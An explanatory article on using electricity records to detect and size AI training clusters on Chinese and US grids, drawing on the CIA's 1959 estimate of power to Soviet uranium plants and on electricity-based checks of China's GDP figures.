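# Electricity use as evidence of AI training clusters under state-owned and market power grids

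## How an AI training cluster appears in electricity data

An AI training cluster is a large group of AI chips networked to train one model. Such clusters draw tens to hundreds of megawatts, and the largest approach a gigawatt, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. A customer of that size needs a high-voltage line, a substation and a supply contract, all of which generate records. Electricity data might therefore help governments and researchers find clusters that owners have not disclosed, or check the figures that owners have announced.

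Analysts used electricity data as evidence before AI training clusters existed. In 1959 the CIA estimated how much power the Soviet Union was supplying to its uranium plants, and economists later compared China's electricity use with its reported economic growth. How well the method works for AI depends on how reliably one can estimate a cluster's power use from its chips and which grid records an outsider can get.

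### From chips to megawatts

Power is the rate at which a customer uses electricity at a given moment, measured in watts. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts. Energy is power added up over time, so a one-kilowatt heater that runs for an hour uses one kilowatt-hour (kWh). Grid planners care mostly about power, because lines and transformers have to carry the highest load. Bills and official statistics mostly report energy.

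The total energy a cluster used indicates its size only if one also knows how long it ran. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Electricity Demand and Grid Impacts of AI Data Centers*, cite an estimate that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took 1.29 million kWh over 14.8 days on 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips. That is an average load of about 3.6 MW. A 10 MW cluster could have used the same energy in under five and a half days, and a 100 MW cluster in about thirteen hours.

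Going from a chip count to a load on the grid takes two multiplications:

facility load = number of chips × power per chip with its share of the server × overhead for cooling and other equipment

Nvidia's H100 is no longer its newest chip, but it is still the common unit for comparing clusters. A server normally holds eight H100s, along with ordinary processors, memory, network cards and fans, and Nvidia lists the whole server's maximum draw as 10.2 kW. A cluster of 10,000 H100s therefore needs 1,250 servers, which together draw at most 12.75 MW.

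In practice, the servers draw less than their rated maximum. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports that one eight-chip H100 server never drew more than about 8.4 kilowatts while training an image classifier and a language model, even with the chips almost fully busy. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) combines those measurements with published data from runs on many servers at once, and finds that even demanding training jobs averaged no more than 76 percent of the rated maximum. At 76 percent, the 1,250 servers would average about 9.7 MW. The same study found that estimates based on the rated maximum, a common method, were off by 27 to 37 percent. The measurements come from systems that are small by the standards of current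 clusters, but they are much better evidence than a data sheet.

Overhead adds to the computing load. It is usually measured by power usage effectiveness (PUE), a facility's total electricity use divided by the part that goes to computing equipment. Chen and colleagues give a PUE of about 1.5 to 1.6 for a typical corporate data center and below 1.3 for large modern ones, with Google reporting 1.09 across its own. The example cluster would therefore average between 10.6 MW at Google's PUE and 12.6 MW at a PUE of 1.3.

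*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how inspectors might find hidden AI facilities, uses a round figure of 10 MW for 10,000 H100s. That is about right for the servers and a little low for the whole building. A cluster drawing 10 MW continuously uses 7.2 million kWh in a 30-day month. Ten megawatts would supply 2,500 homes at the peak-hour consumption that the Texas grid operator assumes for a home.

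The amount of power the owner requests from the grid is higher, because it has to cover the worst hour of the hottest day. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group estimates the size of data centers, starts from server power, adds 14 percent for other computing equipment such as network switches, and multiplies by a peak overhead of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies or 1.4 for others. Applied to Nvidia's maximum server power, this method gives between 17 and 20 MW for the same 10,000 chips. An analyst who reads 20 MW in a planning document and applies the 10 MW rule would credit the owner with twice as many chips as it has.

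### The records between the power plant and the chip

The earliest trace of a cluster is a connection request, which a developer files months or years before the site draws any power. The best-documented requests are in Texas, where the main grid operator is the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT). ERCOT (2026) defines a large user as a single site with a peak demand above 75 MW. By mid-2026 it was tracking more than 438,000 MW of requests from such users, nearly 90 percent of it for data centers. In a late July presentation, ERCOT (2026) put the June total at about 474,000 MW. The Texas grid's record demand at the time was 85,508 MW, so these projects cannot all be built, at least not soon. ERCOT acknowledges that some will never be built. A developer may also file for the same project in several places, and a 2025 Texas law requires applicants to disclose similar requests.

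Even an approved request overstates the eventual load. Gravois (2025), in *ERCOT Large Load Loss/Reduction Events 2020-2024*, reported that large sites in Texas had approval to draw 6,779 MW. The highest loads ERCOT had observed at each site added up to 4,616 MW, and the most the sites had ever drawn together was 3,352 MW, just under half the approved amount. Bitcoin miners probably account for some of the gap, since they often shut down when power is expensive. A request is therefore better evidence that someone wants to build than of how many chips are running. It may not identify the builder either. In August 2026 the governor of Texas ordered an audit of every data center request in the queue, which suggests that the existing files lacked some of this information. Projects that did not disclose their ownership and other details could lose access to the grid, according to Patel (2026),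 in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*. ERCOT, the grid operator, aimed to finish the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*).

The next part of the chain is the substation, where transformers step the voltage down for the site. Its voltage roughly indicates the site's size. Chen and colleagues put American sites under 10 MW at around 13 kilovolts and those above 100 MW at 115 to 230 kilovolts. The substation is also the only part of the chain that an outsider can see without permission. Epoch AI looks for substations in satellite images, along with cooling equipment and backup generators. American substations usually look like a grey slab with boxes and cables on top, while in China a plain rectangular building often covers the equipment and can be recognized only by its cables. A photograph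 doesn't show how much current the cables carry, so a substation with room for 200 MW looks the same whether the customer is drawing 200 MW or 20 MW.

The customer's meter provides the best record of its electricity use, but it is also the record that grid companies guard most closely. ERCOT's market rules (2026) classify meter data traceable to a specific customer as protected information. Protection lapses after 180 days for data about a particular electricity retailer, but the clause on individual customers sets no expiry date.

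The public mostly sees totals, which utilities compile by type of customer and pass to statistical agencies. The monthly utility survey of the EIA, the statistics agency of the US Department of Energy, has four sectors, and its instructions place data centers and cryptocurrency mines in "commercial", together with hotels, restaurants, shops and street lighting. California collects more detail. The California Energy Commission's *Instructions for CEC-1306A* (2025) require utilities to report monthly electricity use by county and six-digit industry code, with the number of customers under each code. If a county had only one customer under the data-processing code, that line would show the customer's own monthly use, which helps explain why utilities can ask the commission to keep items confidential. If a utility files a cluster carelessly, for example under the code for "unclassified" customers,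 or the owner describes it as something else, it will be missing from the category where an analyst would look for it.

The example 10 MW cluster is almost invisible in regional electricity data. Market operators publish hourly load, but 10 MW is about 0.01 percent of the Texas peak, and ordinary changes in the weather move demand by far more. A gigawatt cluster would be a little over 1 percent of that peak. National statistics are even less detailed. The world's data centers used about 415 billion kWh in 2024, according to International Energy Agency figures that Chen and colleagues cite, while the example cluster would use less than 0.09 billion kWh in a full year.

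### Who holds the records

The central government controls the two companies that run most of China's grid. State Grid Corporation of China serves most of the country, and China Southern Power Grid serves five southern provinces and regions. Western Inner Mongolia, an important area for data centers, has a separate grid company under the regional government. In the United States, many organizations share the work. Utilities own the wires, and in much of the country a market operator balances supply and demand for dozens of utilities. ERCOT does this in Texas, and PJM does it in all or part of thirteen states from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM's territory includes northern Virginia, where data centers are densely concentrated.

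| Record | State-owned grid (China) | Market grid (United States) |
|---|---|---|
| Connection request | Grid company | Utility; for large sites in Texas, ERCOT as well |
| Substation capacity and power flow | Grid company | Utility or other owner of the line; market operator for the high-voltage network |
| Customer meter | Grid company | Utility; in Texas, the retailer and ERCOT as well |
| Sector code | Grid company, which passes totals to the authorities | Utility, which reports totals to state and federal agencies |
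| Regional load | Grid company's control centers | Market operator |
| National statistics | National Energy Administration and other state bodies | EIA |

In China a single company can follow a customer from its application to its monthly bill, so the government could get a list of every site that draws more than 10 MW around the clock by asking very few people. Outsiders also have few people to ask, and all of them answer to the state, which decides what to publish.

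No American organization has such a complete view. The Energy Systems Integration Group, an association of grid engineers, notes that utilities historically handled connection requests of every size themselves, and argues that the growth of large loads now calls for more coordination with market operators (ESIG 2026). A 10,000-chip cluster in Texas would fall well below ERCOT's 75 MW threshold and might never appear in its count of large users. But scattered records also give outsiders more places to look, and a company that wants to hide a cluster has to keep it out of all of them. A local air-quality permit may list the backup generators, a state regulator may hold hearings on a new transmission line, and a lawsuit may force the release of documents.

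In the United States, the divide between secrecy and openness in the table does not match the divide between public and private ownership. The EIA's survey has ownership codes for municipal, state and federal utilities, investor-owned companies and customer-owned cooperatives. A city-owned utility that takes part fills in the same form as an investor-owned one, under the same disclosure terms. Competition does not make a grid transparent either, since the Texas rule that shields individual meters applies in one of the most competitive electricity markets in the country. Outsiders depend on whether someone other than the grid's owner can compel publication, and whether independent records exist to check the published data against.

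### Four questions for electricity evidence

Finding a cluster can mean determining whether it exists, where it is, how large it is, or what it is used for. A record that is useful for one of these questions may be worthless for another, so it helps to ask them separately.

To establish that a cluster exists, an analyst has to distinguish a new load from everything else on the grid, which is easier when the data cover a smaller area. An extra 7.2 million kWh a month is too small to notice in a national total, but it could double a small-town utility's commercial sales from one season to the next. The EIA may publish much of the data it collects under each utility's name, and it warns that where one or two respondents dominate a statistic, a knowledgeable person may be able to work out what they reported.

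Physical evidence is most useful for locating a cluster. A county's total electricity use narrows the search, and the substation and its power line can confirm the exact site. National figures by sector don't help locate a cluster, even when they are accurate.

Meter data is the best electricity evidence of a cluster's size, and connection requests are much less reliable. With either, the analyst must still convert megawatts into chips. That requires knowing the type of chip, because newer ones do more computing per watt, so 10 MW of recent hardware can equal considerably more than 10,000 H100s. Estimates made without meter data are rougher but still useful. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, Epoch AI had six sources for the capacity of each building. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW. It believes its estimates of the power used for computing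 are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 percent of the time. That is accurate enough to distinguish a 100 MW site from a gigawatt one, but not to check whether an owner has kept to a precise limit.

Use is the hardest of the four to determine. Epoch AI sometimes cannot tell who is using a data center, even when it knows the buildings and has worked out the power, because AI companies rent computing from cloud providers under secret contracts. How the load changes over time offers a clue. Chen and colleagues describe how training keeps chips near full capacity day and night for weeks, while inference, which means running a finished model for users, rises and falls with the working day. Hourly meter readings should therefore be flat during training, although power can swing sharply within seconds. Chen and colleagues' example profiles come from experiments with GPT-2, a small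 model from 2019, and a real site may well mix training and inference.

Many facilities besides AI training clusters draw steady power. Data centers of all kinds run around the clock because idle equipment earns nothing. Koopmanschap and Barten also list cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges, cold-storage warehouses, aluminium smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospitals and university campuses. Together these form the reference class for a training cluster, meaning all the customers whose electricity use looks like a cluster's. The class shrinks as the load grows, because far fewer businesses draw a steady 500 MW than a steady 1 MW. The comparison also works only for power taken from the grid, since an owner who generates electricity on site can keep part or all of the load off the utility's meter. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a utility would notice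 a 10 MW load but could not identify it as AI from its size alone. To narrow the possibilities, an analyst would need something besides electricity data, such as a satellite image of the cooling equipment.

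## The CIA's 1959 estimate of power supplied to Soviet uranium plants

In the late 1950s the CIA tried to estimate how much electricity was reaching secret plants in the Urals, where the Soviet Union made uranium and plutonium for nuclear weapons. The agency already knew roughly where the plants were and wanted to know how much they could produce. The CIA analyst Henry Lowenhaupt explained in *The Decryption of a Picture*, an article for the agency's internal journal, that a plant's output of fissionable material was directly proportional to the power it consumed.

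The reason is clearest for the uranium plant at Verkh Neyvinsk, which used gaseous diffusion to separate U-235, the isotope that bombs need, from the much more common U-238. Compressors pushed uranium gas through porous barriers, which the lighter U-235 crosses slightly more easily. Each pass changes the mixture very little, so a plant repeats the step thousands of times, with the compressors running day and night. American analysts who studied a similar Chinese plant in 1963 estimated that weapon-grade uranium required about 4,000 compressor stages, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a research and policy group.

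The CIA was interested in two other sites in the Urals. One, Kyshtym, made plutonium. The other was a closed area farther north, near Nizhnyaya Tura, whose purpose the agency did not know. Oleg Bukharin writes in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* that figures for uranium and plutonium, together with information on warhead designs, would let analysts estimate the size of the Soviet stockpile.

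The Soviet Union classified information about electricity in the Urals. Censors checked every published article, and the authorities restricted travel to most of the region. The CIA had only two serious accounts of the whole network, both of them 1944 reports that German intelligence had prepared for the German general staff.

### Reading a censored photograph

The CIA gave the problem to Charles Reeves, who had controlled the generation and flow of power around Boston for the Boston Edison Company. In August 1958 he showed Lowenhaupt a photograph from the July issue of *Ogonëk*, a Soviet picture magazine, of engineers in the Sverdlovsk dispatch office, which ran the Urals grid. A large diagram of power stations, lines and substations covered the wall behind them. Censors had taped over the names and meters, and someone had cropped the picture. Reeves had never seen a Russian dispatch office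 and did not know what the symbols meant.

Reeves and Lowenhaupt began by listing what they had to work out. The board might cover only the Sverdlovsk area or most of the Urals, and north might be in any direction. A dot might stand for a generator, a switch or a transformer. Reeves had a few facts to test these possibilities against. For example, British power engineers had visited two large stations in 1957 and found five generators at one and eight at the other.

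The first station Reeves identified was the Kama hydroelectric plant near Perm, which was unusual in having 24 small generators. A meter in front of the board hid the dots, but the rectangle was long enough to hold 24 of them, and Reeves recognized the layout of the lines from a diagram in a Soviet trade journal. Soviet publications had also reported that two 220-kilovolt lines ran from Kama to a "South Substation" serving Sverdlovsk, where they met a line from the southern Urals. Reeves followed those lines across the board to the next stations. The rectangles where he expected the two stations the British had visited had five and eight dots. He now knew that north was to the left and that the board mainly showed 110- and 220-kilovolt lines.

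Filling in the rest took another five months. Reeves later said he had used 103 references from Soviet newspapers and technical journals, 4 reports from visiting delegations, 11 from returned prisoners of war and perhaps 25 local photographs. Lowenhaupt thought the count was probably low. One of the most useful items was a short 1948 report on a Moscow conference that had planned the expansion of power in the Urals, which Reeves correctly treated as a plan for supplying the atomic sites. Another was a book the Soviets published in late 1958 to celebrate forty years of electric power in the region.

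The hardest problem was that the trade press had described two 220-kilovolt lines from Nizhnyaya Tura to Sverdlovsk, but the photograph showed only one arriving there from the north. Reeves solved it with the anniversary book, which gave the first line's length as 102 miles. He measured 102 miles along the railway from Nizhnyaya Tura and reached Verkh Neyvinsk, well short of Sverdlovsk. The censors had allowed the line's true length to be published with a false destination. He then checked other distances against press reports of how many miles of line the Soviets had built each quarter or year, and could account for all of them.

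The United States had released camera balloons to drift across the Soviet Union, and their uncensored photographs showed the strips cleared through forest for power lines. Reeves had not been able to locate South Substation to within 20 miles, and had wondered whether it was a cover name for the uranium plant's substation. A balloon photograph showed that it was well south of Sverdlovsk. A photograph from another balloon showed the 220-kilovolt route passing the industrial city of Nizhniy Tagil without serving it. Reeves concluded that the large power station at Nizhnyaya Tura existed only to supply the two atomic sites.

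### From the network to megawatts

Reeves could now say that seven 110-kilovolt lines and three 220-kilovolt lines supplied Verkh Neyvinsk. To find how much power they carried, he used a rule from the theory of electrical networks that the power flowing into any point of a grid equals the power flowing out, apart from small losses. An analyst who knows how much power the nearby stations generate and how much the towns along the way use can subtract to estimate how much goes to the remaining customer.

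The US National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR* (1961) puts the capacity of the Nizhnyaya Tura station at 550 MW. Reeves judged that the atomic site beside it used up to 100 MW. If the station ran at full output and supplied only that site and the Verkh Neyvinsk plant, at least 450 MW went to Verkh Neyvinsk, and other stations had to supply the rest of that plant's needs.

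Working from the substation symbols would have been quicker. If the dots nearest the lines were transformers, Reeves could have used their number and size to estimate the flow within narrow limits, but the estimate would have been meaningless if they were switches. He relied on lines and generators instead, so he did not have to tell transformers from switches. Analysts later faced that problem when they began to study substations in satellite images, as they did at Huawei's Horinger data center in Inner Mongolia.

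In April 1959 he estimated the supply to Verkh Neyvinsk at 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15 percent, about half of what the American plant at Oak Ridge used. He estimated the supply to the plutonium works at Kyshtym at 150 MW, plus or minus 30 percent.

That July an American U-2 spy plane photographed Verkh Neyvinsk and Nizhnyaya Tura. The substations were much as Reeves had deduced, although the *Ogonëk* picture had cut one of them off. The disputed dots were indeed switches. The CIA studied the photographs in detail and concluded that his figure for Verkh Neyvinsk was about 10 percent too high, which would put the true load at a little over 900 MW, within his margin of error. Cloud covered Kyshtym, so his estimate for that site went unchecked.

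This result is impressive, but the figure used to check it was also an estimate, since nobody at the CIA had meter readings from the Soviet plants. Lowenhaupt recalls in *Mission to Birch Woods* that experts could need months to interpret a single U-2 picture of an atomic plant, because the Soviets had engineered their plants differently from American ones. The photographs most directly confirmed Reeves's work on the layout of power lines and substations.

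### Estimating by subtraction

While Reeves traced lines, economists elsewhere in the CIA were trying to reach the same figure from regional totals:

hidden consumption = electricity generated − losses − ordinary consumption

They worked in kilowatt-hours, which suited ordinary factories whose load rose and fell. CIA managers doubted that either method, or both together, would give a reliable figure.

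When analysts estimate a secret plant's power use by subtraction, any error in their figure for ordinary customers carries over into the estimate for the plant. Suppose a region generates an average of 5,000 MW, of which ordinary customers use 4,000 MW and the plant uses 1,000 MW. If analysts underestimate ordinary use by 5 percent, their estimate for the plant will be 1,200 MW, which is 20 percent too high. This percentage error grows as the plant's share of the total shrinks.

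The Urals suited this subtraction method fairly well. The National Photographic Interpretation Center put the region's available capacity at about 6,500 MW, so Verkh Neyvinsk was using the equivalent of roughly a seventh of it. In Texas, even a gigawatt AI cluster would use only about 1 percent of peak demand, so a 1 percent error in the estimate of everyone else's use could hide most of the cluster's use. Subtraction would work better for a small utility or a single county.

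Reeves needed to know only what happened on the lines around the plants, not what the whole region consumed. But his method required a detailed map of the network, while the economists could start without one. The two groups later spent a year combining their work into a history of the power supply to the Urals atomic sites from 1947 to 1957.

Subtraction can also point to unidentified customers. The 1961 report answered a request to look for major new industries between Sverdlovsk and Verkhniy Ufaley that might explain the large amount of power available there. The analysts found none in the cloud-free areas. But they saw two probable 110-kilovolt lines entering a cloud-covered area near the town of Arti, where their maps showed no industry that would need them. They suggested that the power might serve an undisclosed purpose, which they could not identify.

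### How far the comparison with AI clusters holds

The Urals case is good evidence that an outsider can measure a very large load on a state-owned grid against the owner's wishes, but much weaker evidence that electricity data can find a site. The CIA knew of Verkh Neyvinsk and Kyshtym before Reeves began, and it found another uranium plant, near Tomsk in Siberia, without electricity data. According to *Mission to Birch Woods*, a German prisoner of war who had worked as a tailor described a fenced area where about 12,000 convicts had gone to work in 1949. In 1956 a CIA officer obtained a fur hat from a man who had lived in Tomsk, and laboratories found traces of slightly enriched uranium on it. Lowenhaupt chose the location the tailor had given as the target for a U-2 flight in August 1957, which found the plant there.

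Reeves also took eight months to produce his estimate after first seeing the photograph, which was taken some time between mid-1957 and July 1958. His figure therefore described the grid as it had been nine months to nearly two years earlier. That delay mattered less for a plant that had taken years to build than it would for a cluster whose owner keeps adding chips.

A later American estimate went wrong partly because of this kind of delay. *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (July 1963) assessed the Chinese uranium plant at Lanzhou from aerial photographs. Only one of its two power lines appeared complete, and only two of a probable 38 transformers stood beside the main building. The analysts also judged the building too small to make weapon-grade uranium, and concluded that China could not produce any there before 1966. Burr (2014) recounts in *The United States and the Chinese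 Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* that China tested a bomb made with uranium from Lanzhou in October 1964. The U-2 photographs probably showed the power supply accurately at the time. The analysts' larger mistake was about the building, and Arms Control Wonk's *Historical Note on the Jinkouhe Gaseous Diffusion Plant* adds that an early mismeasurement of the main hall at Lanzhou made estimates of China's enrichment uncertain for decades.

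The Soviet government found it harder to hide power lines than most other things at its plants. In 1945 the project's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, urged the government to put its first plutonium plant beside a lake so that it wouldn't need cooling towers, whose steam would have revealed it. The plant would still need transmission lines. The engineers who built the grid also needed journals in which to discuss it, and officials liked to celebrate new construction. A government trying to hide an AI cluster today would also find it hard to hide a high-voltage line, although it could generate power at the site or place the cluster among other large customers.

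Analysts could learn little about a site's purpose from electricity data. Reeves's figure of up to 100 MW for Nizhnyaya Tura did not show what the site was for, and the Soviets turned out to be making and storing nuclear weapons there. Even a known uranium plant could serve more than one purpose, since the same equipment can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs. Podvig (2011), in *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia*, estimates that about a third of all Soviet enrichment work up to the end of 1987 went to uses other than weapon-grade uranium, mostly reactor fuel. The same difficulty arises with an AI cluster that can either train a model or run one for customers.

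### From power to output

The CIA's final step, estimating uranium output from the power supplied, was much less certain than its measurement of the power. Bukharin writes that by 1965 American intelligence had reasonably accurate figures for the power going into Soviet diffusion plants but was very unsure how efficiently the plants used it, and so how much uranium they produced.

Podvig puts the capacity at Verkh Neyvinsk at about 900,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment, a year at the end of 1957. A load of 910 MW amounts to about 8 billion kWh a year, or nearly 9,000 kWh per unit. The usual textbook figure for gaseous diffusion, which reflects later Western plants, is about 2,500 kWh per unit. An analyst who used that figure would have overestimated the plant's capacity by a factor of about three and a half, even with a perfect measurement of its power.

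Centrifuges, which separate the isotopes by spinning the gas at high speed, then changed the ratio far more. Modern ones need only about 50 kWh per unit. The Soviets started a pilot plant with about 2,400 centrifuges at Verkh Neyvinsk in 1957, while Reeves's colleagues were still unsure whether anyone could measure the site's power. A full-scale centrifuge plant followed there. Bukharin says it was complete and running by 1964, while Podvig says it opened in three phases between 1964 and 1966 and raised the site's capacity by about 40 percent, or roughly 720,000 units a year. At the modern rate, it would have needed about 4 MW. Even if the early machines used five times as much, the extra load would have been about 20 MW, far too small to notice within a margin of 150 MW.

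American intelligence missed the change. In a July 1964 national estimate, analysts judged that the Soviet diffusion plants were so large that significant production by centrifuge was unlikely. Other Americans were already taking the technology seriously. *Nth Power Evaluation* (Levin, Powers and Von Halle, 1964), a secret Oak Ridge study completed four months earlier, assessed whether further countries could build a bomb with an open or clandestine centrifuge plant. The Soviets took care to hide their own progress. When Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on their centrifuges, patented a design in the West, Soviet officials decided not to protest because a complaint would have revealed their interest.

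Electricity data remained useful for the older plants, some of which ran until the early 1990s, but it became a poor guide to total production. Podvig's figures indicate that centrifuges provided nearly four-fifths of the capacity at Verkh Neyvinsk by 1971, but the remaining diffusion plant almost certainly used most of the power. An analyst who assumed that the whole site still used diffusion would have missed most of its output, and might have taken a falling load as a sign of falling production.

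AI chips also do more computing per watt with each generation, but the improvement has come in smaller steps, and manufacturers advertise it because their customers pay for electricity. An analyst can therefore estimate an upper limit on a cluster's computing from its electrical load by assuming that the owner has the most efficient chips available. The limit would be too low if the owner had secretly developed much more efficient ones.

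## Electricity as a check on China's GDP figures

The CIA used electricity to estimate the output of individual secret plants. Economists have since tried to estimate the output of China's whole economy in a similar way, because many of them distrust its official figures for gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces. The dispute over these figures is also about how honestly China reports its electricity use, so it matters to anyone hoping to find AI clusters in Chinese statistics.

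An American embassy cable later released by WikiLeaks describes a March 2007 conversation between the ambassador and Li Keqiang, then Communist Party secretary of the northeastern province of Liaoning and later China's premier. Li called GDP figures "man-made" and therefore unreliable. To judge Liaoning's economy, he looked at electricity consumption, which had risen 10 percent the year before, rail cargo volume and bank lending. He said with a smile that other statistics were "for reference only". He thought the rail figure was fairly accurate because the railway charges by weight, and the lending figure because banks charge interest.

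Utilities have to know how much electricity their customers use in order to bill them, and customers have a reason to complain if the bill is too high. Statisticians calculate GDP from surveys, company accounts and adjustments for inflation, without this check from billing.

Analysts turned the remark into the Li Keqiang index, usually a simple average:

Li Keqiang index = (electricity growth + rail freight growth + bank loan growth) ÷ 3

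Li's remark gives no reason to weight electricity, freight and loans equally, and other versions of the index don't. *China's GDP Growth May be Understated* (Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin, 2017) mentions a Bloomberg version that gives electricity and loans 40 percent each and freight 20 percent. Clark and colleagues used satellite images to estimate their own weights, which were 33 percent for electricity, 8 percent for freight and 59 percent for loans. Suppose electricity use grows 2 percent in a year, freight falls 10 percent and loans grow 13 percent. The simple average is 1.7 percent, Bloomberg's weights give 4.0 percent and the satellite-based weights give 7.5 percent. These averages need rescaling before they can serve as estimates of GDP growth, since lending often grows faster than the economy. Clark and colleagues rescale the index to match official GDP growth from 2005 to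 2012.

### Wallace's test of provincial growth

The political scientist Jeremy Wallace argued that officials would have most reason to falsify politically sensitive economic figures at politically sensitive times, and would do so more often in dictatorships, without a free press and elections to expose and punish them. An authoritarian government's own subordinates may also mislead it. China's provincial leaders compete for promotion partly on economic growth, and they have power over the local statisticians who measure it. Clark and colleagues found that from 2004 to 2013 the provinces' reported GDPs added up to an average of 5.6 percent more than the national figure, so the national statisticians were evidently not just adding up the provincial figures.

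Wallace looked for changes over time, because a province that always exaggerated its growth by the same amount would be hard to tell from one that really grew faster. He expected leaders to exaggerate most when a top official was being replaced, because outgoing leaders wanted promotion and new ones wanted to show results. Electricity growth normally follows GDP growth but attracts less attention, so officials had less reason to tamper with the electricity figures. He therefore expected reported GDP to grow faster relative to electricity use in years of turnover.

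He tested this on 30 provinces from 2000 to 2009, leaving out Tibet for lack of data. For each province and year, he subtracted growth in electricity consumption from reported GDP growth and recorded whether the party secretary or governor had changed. Because provinces changed leaders in different years, he could separate the effect of turnover from that of a good or bad year for the whole country. GDP growth minus electricity growth was 0.9 to 1.0 percentage points higher in turnover years, after he allowed for industrial growth, income per person and the size of the service sector.

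Quarterly data for 2001 to 2008 gave an increase of just over 1 point to more than 1.5 points. These data covered electricity production rather than consumption, so Wallace also adjusted for power that provinces bought from each other. An extra 1.5 points could turn a province with middling growth of 10 percent into one of the country's best performers.

On average, reported GDP grew 0.48 points more slowly than electricity in turnover years and 2.94 points more slowly in the following years. Because electricity grew faster in both cases, an analyst who checked only which grew faster would have found nothing suspicious. Wallace interprets the difference of nearly 2.5 points between these gaps as evidence of exaggeration at the end of a leader's term, followed by a correction.

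Another possible explanation is that leaders stimulate the economy before a handover in ways that use little electricity. Wallace checked services and construction, the most likely channels, and the turnover effect remained. That makes falsification the better explanation, although he could observe only when a new leader took office, not when insiders learned of the change. The result also suggests only that the electricity data are more reliable than GDP, since the same pattern would appear if officials inflated both in turnover years but inflated GDP more.

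Wallace's comparison between countries is weaker evidence. The correlation between GDP per person and electricity consumption was 0.85 among democracies and 0.71 among dictatorships, and the dictatorships also reported more GDP for a given amount of electricity. Falsified GDP could cause this, but so could real differences between the two groups, for example if more of the dictatorships depended on oil exports.

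China's electricity and GDP figures diverged during the financial crisis of 2008–09. At the beginning of 2009, electricity production was 10 percent lower than a year earlier, yet reported GDP growth had slowed only to 6.8 percent in the last quarter of 2008. Rail traffic and exports had also dropped much more sharply than GDP. Wallace thought the government seemed to have inflated the well-known GDP figure and reported the more obscure electricity figure accurately, but he considered it hasty to conclude fraud from a single episode.

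### Why electricity and output diverge

A slump in heavy industry can produce the same divergence without fraud. Heavy industry might make 20 percent of an economy's output and use 60 percent of its electricity. If heavy industry then shrinks by 15 percent while everything else grows by 10 percent, total output rises by 5 percent and electricity use falls by 5 percent.

In *China's Slowdown May Be Worse Than Official Data Suggest*, Koech and Wang (2012), two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, compared industrial electricity use with industrial production. In March 2012 Chinese industry used 5.6 percent more electricity than a year earlier. If the relationship from 2011 still held, industrial output should have grown by about 9.3 percent, but the official figure was 11.9 percent. The gap almost disappeared when they treated heavy and light industry separately, because steelmakers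 and other heavy users of electricity had slowed while light industry had sped up.

The discrepancy returned from April to June, when official output figures implied that electricity use should have grown about twice as fast as it did. This is some evidence that the output figures were exaggerated, but Koech and Wang had little electricity data and derived the relationship between output and electricity use from a single year.

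Efficiency also matters, since a factory that replaces its old motors can make the same goods with less power. In one version of their comparison, Koech and Wang found that industry would have grown by 7.5 percent a year with no additional electricity. They considered this too much growth for efficiency to explain.

Weather can change electricity use much faster than either. China used 10.4 percent more electricity in October 2025 than a year earlier, but only 1.6 percent more in October 2026. The National Energy Administration (2026), in *Electricity Consumption Up 3.7% in January–October 2026*, attributes much of the swing to air conditioning. Unusual heat in eastern and central China raised household use by 23.9 percent in October 2025, and household use fell by 6.4 percent in the milder October of 2026. Analysts who compare months or quarters have to remove the effect of weather before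 interpreting the remaining change.

### When officials falsify the electricity figures

Li's remark may also have made electricity a less reliable check, because local officials who know that their superiors watch electricity figures have a reason to falsify them too. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the remark in December 2010, a year after Wallace's data end.

In a June 2012 *New York Times* report reprinted by the Taipei Times (2012), power company executives said local and provincial officials had forced power plant managers to hide from Beijing how far demand had fallen. An executive with access to grid data said electricity consumption in Shandong and Jiangsu provinces had dropped more than 10 percent in May from a year earlier. An economist with ties to the statistics agency said cities and provinces across the country had been reporting flat or slightly rising consumption. The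 National Bureau of Statistics denied that anyone had overstated economic data.

The executives were anonymous, but some physical evidence supported their account. Coal stocks at Qinhuangdao, the port that supplies many southern power plants, had reached a record 9.5 million tonnes because coal was arriving faster than the plants needed it. Coal can also pile up when mines or importers deliver too much, so the stockpile could not prove that officials had falsified anything, but it was a useful check because it did not depend on what the plant managers reported.

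The fund manager Mark Mobius cited the official electricity figures as a reason not to worry about the economy. If the executives were right, officials had inflated the figures he relied on. Koech and Wang, who made their comparison that same summer, would also have underestimated the gap between electricity and reported output. They had assumed that the China Electricity Council, the industry association that supplied their data, had less reason to misreport than the statistics bureau did. The Council may well have been honest and still have received false figures from lower levels.

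### Estimates of China's true growth

Clark and colleagues used satellite images of lights at night to judge which figures to trust. Errors in the images come from clouds and aging satellites and should be unrelated to misreporting in official statistics, so a statistic that follows the lights closely probably follows real economic activity. They arrived at the heavy weight on bank loans by comparing growth across 27 provinces and groups of provinces from 2004 to 2013.

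They then applied the weights to the last quarter of 2015, when a stock market crash had convinced many investors that China was in serious trouble. Some unofficial estimates put growth below 3 percent. The satellite-based weights gave 8.2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 7.1 to 9.2. The official rate on the same measure was 6.6 percent, and the ordinary Li Keqiang index, rescaled in the same way, gave 6.3 percent.

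This is good evidence against a collapse in 2015, but it is not good evidence that growth was 8.2 percent. The estimate is high mainly because bank lending kept growing at 12 or 13 percent a year, and banks can go on lending to projects that produce little. Since the researchers matched their index to official GDP from 2005 to 2012, they also could not detect whether official GDP had been exaggerated all along. Electricity and lights are also not independent measures, because electricity powers the lights. When the researchers corrected for this, loans counted for even more and the estimate rose.

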